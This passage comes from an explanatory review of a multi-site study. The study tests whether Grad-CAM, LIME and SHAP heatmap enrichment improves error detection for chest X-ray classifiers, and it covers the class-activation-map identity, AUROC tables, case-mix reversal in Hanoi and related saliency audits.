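Chapagai and colleagues summarise each heatmap with the location ratio from the introduction, which they call anatomical enrichment, or E. It is the share of the attribution inside the chest region divided by the region's share of the image, so an evenly spread map has an E of 1. Dividing by the region's size matters when comparing hospitals, because they frame the chest differently, and a tighter frame would raise the share of attribution inside the chest even if the classifier behaved identically.

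Chapagai and colleagues find the region with a segmentation network that outlines the lungs and heart. They draw the smallest convex shape around these outlines and enlarge it slightly so that it also covers the corners where fluid collects. The enlarged shape contained, on average, 96% to 99% of the area that radiologists had marked as abnormal, depending on the site.

The region is large and includes both lungs, which limits what enrichment can detect. A map centred on the left lung can get the highest possible score even if the tumour is in the right one. E also has a ceiling, because the attribution inside the chest can't exceed 100%. If the region covers half the picture, E is at most 2, and the median of 1.60 for DenseNet-121's flags at NIH would mean that 80% of the attribution was inside the chest. Fewer than 3% of its flags at any site had an E below 1. Nearly every map therefore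 passed the crude check that the evidence lies in the chest, and a detector could only use differences in E above 1.

Chapagai and colleagues measured location more precisely, by checking whether the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the abnormality outlined by radiologists. On 520 findings from Stanford, it did in 57.5% of cases for DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for ViT-B/16. Other radiologists, asked to mark the most representative point, placed it inside the outline in 88.8% of cases. Results varied widely between findings. For DenseNet-121, the peak fell inside the outline in 96% of cases of enlarged heart at NIH but only 5% of cases of thickened lung lining in Hanoi. This measure can't serve as an error detector, because a detector in use has no outline to compare with, and there is no abnormality to outline when the classifier flags one by mistake.

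### The class-activation-map identity

For DenseNet-121, one can work out exactly how the heatmap relates to the classifier's score. The last convolutional layer produces a grid of N = 100 cells with 1,024 channels. Let Aₖ(u) be the value of channel k in cell u. The network averages each channel over the grid and then applies one linear layer, so the logit of finding c is

z_c = b_c + Σₖ w_kc × (1/N) Σᵤ Aₖ(u)

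The order of the two sums doesn't matter. Summing over the channels first gives

z_c − b_c = (1/N) Σᵤ M_c(u), where M_c(u) = Σₖ w_kc Aₖ(u)

The class activation map M_c gives each cell a share of the evidence, and its average over the cells is the logit minus a constant.

Grad-CAM equals the positive part of M_c divided by N, because its channel weights are average gradients and, by the formula for z_c, the gradient is w_kc/N in every cell. The program can therefore draw the maps for all the findings from a single run of the classifier, without backpropagation. SHAP values for the last layer reduced to rescaled activations through the same kind of identity.

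With enrichment, the map may still add something to the score. Suppose a grid has only four cells, two of them inside the chest, and b_c is 0.

| Map | Cells inside the chest | Cells outside | Logit | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 2 | 0, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 3, 1 | 2, 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 12, 4 | 0, 0 | 4 | 2 |
| D | 6, 2 | −4, 0 | 1 | 2 |

A and B have the same logit but different enrichment, and C has the same enrichment as A but a different logit. This is possible because the identity fixes only the map's total, and enrichment is divided by that total. D's logit is half as large as A's, but their Grad-CAM maps are the same because Grad-CAM drops the negative cell.

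This fits the low correlation noted earlier between enrichment and the margin on real flags. The identity does mean that the heatmap can't be treated as a second opinion, since it comes from the same activations and weights as the score. The identity doesn't apply to ViT-B/16, which has no averaging step before its last layer, so that model tests whether the results depend on this structure.

### Wrong flags

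The two error detectors were the logistic models described earlier. Both used the size of the margin and the mirroring gap (the change in probability when the radiograph is mirrored), and one also used enrichment. Chapagai and colleagues fitted both on half of the NIH test patients and evaluated them on the other half. They then applied the same weights at Stanford and in Hanoi, as a hospital without its own labels would have to.

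The table gives the error AUROC for flagged findings, using Grad-CAM maps.

| Network and site | Margin alone | Enrichment alone | Margin and mirroring | Enrichment added | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.648 | +0.0022 (−0.0011 to 0.0052) |
| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | 0.625 | 0.616 | −0.0087 (−0.0205 to 0.0044) |
| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.669 | 0.646 | −0.0233 (−0.0315 to −0.0155) |
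| ViT-B/16, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.661 | 0.661 | +0.0002 (−0.0023 to 0.0024) |
| ViT-B/16, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | 0.664 | 0.668 | +0.0048 (−0.0004 to 0.0104) |
| ViT-B/16, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | 0.676 | 0.678 | +0.0017 (−0.0037 to 0.0068) |

Enrichment alone was close to chance in five of the six rows. Adding it never clearly improved the detector, and clearly worsened it for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi. The highest upper bound of any interval is 0.0104, so Chapagai and colleagues exclude a gain above 0.011 for a detector calibrated before deployment. With a gain of that size, the detector would correctly order about one more of every hundred pairs of one correct and one incorrect flag.

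This null result is more informative than most because the confidence margin was a weak detector, with an error AUROC between 0.61 and 0.69, which left plenty of room for improvement. CANARY's gains were largest in similar cases, where the softmax probability ranked errors poorly. The sample was also large enough to give narrow intervals, at least at NIH, where the evaluation half contained 9,296 flags from DenseNet-121.

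Chapagai and colleagues attribute the failure to how false positives arise. A confident false positive needs strong evidence for the finding somewhere in the feature map, and this evidence usually sits in the chest, as it does for a true positive.

In Hanoi, 56.6% of DenseNet-121's 1,160 flags were false. Keeping only the half with the largest margins reduced this to 42.1%, compared with 50.3% for the half with the highest enrichment. At NIH, keeping the half with the highest enrichment slightly increased the share of false flags, from 63.6% to 64.8%.

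### The reversal in Hanoi

The detector did harm in Hanoi because one fitted weight had the wrong sign for that site. At NIH, flags with more concentrated maps were wrong slightly more often than others with the same margin and mirroring gap. Fitting the detector there therefore gave enrichment (E) a weight of −0.071 per standard deviation, which multiplies the estimated odds of a correct flag by 0.93. In Hanoi, flags with more concentrated maps were right more often, so the NIH weight lowered the estimated odds for the flags that were more likely to be correct. When Chapagai and colleagues refitted the detector in Hanoi, the weight became +0.348, which multiplies the odds by 1.42.

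The mirroring gap also transferred badly. Its error AUROC in Hanoi was 0.489, and including it lowered the AUROC from 0.685 for the plain margin to 0.669, so the margin alone would have worked best there.

Much of the reversal probably comes from case mix, meaning which findings the network flags at each hospital and how often each is wrong. Typical enrichment differs between findings. Suppose maps for an enlarged heart are always more concentrated than maps for infiltration (a hazy patch in the lung), and enrichment is unrelated to correctness within each finding. If 30 of 100 heart flags and 40 of 100 infiltration flags are correct at one hospital, enrichment has a pooled AUROC of 0.45. If 60 and 30 are correct at another, the AUROC is 0.65, so the pooled association between enrichment and correctness reverses even though the maps are unchanged.

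The published counts for these two findings fit this explanation.

| DenseNet-121 | NIH | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart: radiographs with the finding | 2.5% | 10.3% |
| Enlarged heart: share of all flags | 3.4% | 15.4% |
| Enlarged heart: median enrichment of flags | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| Infiltration: radiographs with the finding | 17.8% | 1.9% |
| Infiltration: share of all flags | 21.8% | 16.8% |
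| Infiltration: median enrichment of flags | 1.44 | 1.33 |

Infiltration was common at NIH and rare in Hanoi, but DenseNet-121 still flagged 195 cases of it in Hanoi. Only 58 radiographs there showed infiltration, so at least 70% of those flags were false. The infiltration flags also had unusually low enrichment, so low enrichment was associated with errors in Hanoi partly because it indicated that a flag was for infiltration. The type of finding would have given the detectors this information without a heatmap, but neither received it as an input.

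Within single findings, enrichment was close to chance both in Hanoi and at NIH, where its median AUROC was 0.51. Across the three sites, DenseNet-121 had 20 combinations of finding and site with enough right and wrong flags to test. Enrichment was better than chance in 3 of them, and the margin was better than chance in 14. ViT-B/16 had 23 such combinations. Enrichment was better than chance in none of them and worse than chance in 6, while the margin was better than chance in 18.

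Case mix also hid a change in DenseNet-121's maps. Their median enrichment over all flags was nearly the same at NIH (1.60) and Stanford (1.59), but the maps were less concentrated at Stanford for five of the six findings with enough flags. Such shifts might help a hospital notice that its images differ from the training data. For ViT-B/16, however, the shifts went in both directions, so a shift alone does little to show whether the decisions have become less reliable.

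Label quality is another possible cause of the reversal. A program extracted the NIH labels from written reports, so some apparent false positives at NIH are probably real findings that the labels missed. If a share q of the apparently false flags are really correct, and their maps resemble those of other correct flags, then

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − q) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

With q = 0.2, a true AUROC of 0.55 would appear as 0.54. Label errors of this kind can hide a weak signal but can't reverse it. Mislabelled flags could produce a negative weight only if their maps were more concentrated than those of typical correct flags, which is possible if the reports tended to omit certain findings. The sites also used different types of radiograph. All of Hanoi's images were taken from back to front, whereas almost two in five at NIH were taken from front to back.

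Enrichment did not clearly improve error detection for flags, even when the detector was refitted with local labels. In Hanoi, adding it to the refitted detector changed DenseNet-121's error AUROC by +0.0091, with an interval from −0.0080 to 0.0240. Enrichment was informative there and nearly unrelated to the margin, but the expected gain is still small. If the scores of right and wrong flags were normally distributed with equal variance, the margin (AUROC 0.685) and enrichment (0.618) would together reach 0.71 if uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.15 they would reach 0.70, about 0.02 more than the margin alone. The interval includes a gain of that size, so the Hanoi result rules out only a large gain.

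### Missed findings

Enrichment did better on the decisions that the classifier did not flag, where the errors are missed findings. Its error AUROC for DenseNet-121 was 0.351 at NIH, 0.300 at Stanford and 0.221 in Hanoi. Values below 0.5 mean that missed findings had more concentrated maps than correct negatives, so a detector can reverse the score and use it. At Stanford the reversed score would have an AUROC of 0.700, about the same as the margin's 0.697.

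A missed finding often has strong evidence that falls just short of the threshold. The map then concentrates on that evidence, whereas a clear negative leaves only faint, scattered traces. The margin also measures how close a decision came to the threshold, and for these decisions enrichment and the size of the margin had rank correlations between −0.36 and −0.50. At NIH, enrichment added nothing to a detector that already had the margin and the mirroring gap. It got a weight of only −0.01 and raised the AUROC by 0.0000.

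The gains elsewhere were also small with the NIH weights. Refitting the detectors with local labels produced clear gains in three combinations of network and site, and these gains were the largest in the study.

| Network and site | Margin alone | Enrichment alone | Change with NIH weights | Change after refitting (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, Stanford | 0.585 | 0.403 | +0.008 | +0.052 (0.028 to 0.078) |
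| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 0.697 | 0.300 | +0.001 | +0.030 (0.020 to 0.041) |
| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | 0.842 | 0.221 | +0.002 | +0.024 (0.018 to 0.029) |

All three intervals exclude zero, so heatmaps can add some information to confidence under some conditions. Chapagai and colleagues added the refitting after the planned analysis and call it exploratory. They also point out that the information was site-specific, since DenseNet-121's weight for enrichment was nearly zero at NIH, −0.50 at Stanford and −0.71 in Hanoi.

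These gains might again reflect the type of finding. At Stanford, DenseNet-121 missed about 190 of 220 enlarged hearts and 120 of 121 cases of oedema, together more than half of its 595 misses. Flagged hearts had the most concentrated maps of any finding. If the same is true of unflagged hearts, high enrichment partly identifies a finding that the network often misses. A detector given the type of finding could learn the same thing from the same local labels.

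Those labels would probably be better used to reset the thresholds. The margin measures the distance from the threshold, so a threshold that is far too high for oedema gives every missed case a reassuringly large margin. A new threshold would turn many of these misses into correct flags and make margins comparable between findings again. Chapagai and colleagues likewise recommend using local labels for thresholds and confidence scores before heatmaps. No published result seems to show how much enrichment adds after that correction.

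### Other maps and human readers

The results in the tables come from Grad-CAM, but LIME and SHAP gave similar results on smaller samples of up to 500 radiographs per site. For DenseNet-121, enrichment calculated from LIME had an error AUROC for flags of 0.496 at NIH and 0.600 in Hanoi, and the SHAP values were 0.454 and 0.556, so the change between hospitals wasn't specific to Grad-CAM. For ViT-B/16, the AUROCs from both methods were between 0.470 and 0.544 at every site. This check matters most for the transformer, where Grad-CAM agreed poorly with the other two methods. Chapagai and colleagues did not try attribution methods designed for transformers.

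They also tested whether the maps depended on what the networks had learned by replacing the last layer's weights with random ones. The maps changed, as meaningful maps should. The rank correlation between the old and new maps was 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and −0.125 for ViT-B/16. So enrichment failed as an error score even though the maps reflected the trained weights.

The study uses only one summary of each map, and others might work better. One alternative is to use a region specific to the finding, since the segmentation already outlines the heart and a map for an enlarged heart should concentrate there. Another is to measure disagreement between explanation methods. LIME and Grad-CAM enrichment were only weakly correlated for DenseNet-121, and nobody has tested whether they disagree more on wrong flags.

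A heatmap also shows a radiologist far more than a single ratio does. Chapagai and colleagues ran no reader study, so their results don't show whether doctors would catch more errors with the maps. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) showed that such studies are feasible by testing three types of explanation with 85 healthcare practitioners, who analysed chest X-rays together with an AI system. Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomised study of hospital diagnosis in which explanations did not offset the harm that a systematically biased model did to clinicians' judgements.

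### Other medical images

The idea that a misplaced heatmap reveals an error often comes from looking at examples. *Dental anomaly detection using intraoral photos via deep learning* reports that saliency maps for wrong predictions often highlighted irrelevant areas, such as the gums or the gaps between teeth. The researchers hoped experts could learn from this when not to trust the model. But the maps they describe for correct predictions are chosen examples. Without a count of how often correct predictions also have misplaced maps, we can't tell how many false alarms we would get by treating such maps as signs of error.

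Systematic counts on chest radiographs suggest the opposite. In *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) audited 1,528 Integrated Gradients maps from three networks, using VinDr-CXR, which also supplied the Hanoi test images. Even for correct predictions, at most 15.3% of the attribution fell inside the boxes radiologists had drawn around abnormalities. When a network predicted the wrong abnormality, its map still put an average of 9.8% more attribution on the real abnormal regions than expected by chance.

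Replacing the whole chest with a perfect outline of the abnormality would still leave false positives of this kind undetected, because the evidence is in the right place and only the name is wrong. Zain and colleagues also divided missed findings into "attentive" and "blind" ones. For one of the three networks, a transformer called Swin-B, 51.4% of the misses were attentive, including every missed enlarged heart. Attentive misses resemble the near misses at Stanford and in Hanoi, in which the map concentrated on evidence too weak to trigger a flag.

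Their DenseNet-121 marginally failed the test with random weights, with a correlation of 0.512 between the old and new maps. The network of the same design in the three-site study passed easily with Grad-CAM. A map that stays similar after random weights replace the trained ones partly shows the image itself, and that part can't help detect the network's errors. Zain and colleagues conclude that overlap between a map and an annotated box isn't evidence of a correct diagnosis. They recommend their audit as a warning step before deployment, alongside ordinary error analysis. The audit requires radiologists' boxes, so it can't check new patients.

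Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, found that Grad-CAM located abnormalities better when the model was more confident. A well-placed heatmap therefore partly repeats the information in the probability printed next to it. Enrichment on flagged findings was an exception because it was nearly unrelated to the margin, but it was also nearly unrelated to correctness.

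The study most similar to the three-site study is a 2026 preprint by Ademola and Bodhani on deferral to humans in chest X-ray diagnosis. According to Chapagai and colleagues, it combined explanation quality with confidence to decide which cases to pass to a doctor, and reported marginal gains within one dataset. Gains that small are compatible with the upper bound of 0.011, although the two studies measured explanation quality differently. A test within one dataset fits and evaluates its weights on similar cases, so it couldn't have detected a reversal like the one in Hanoi.
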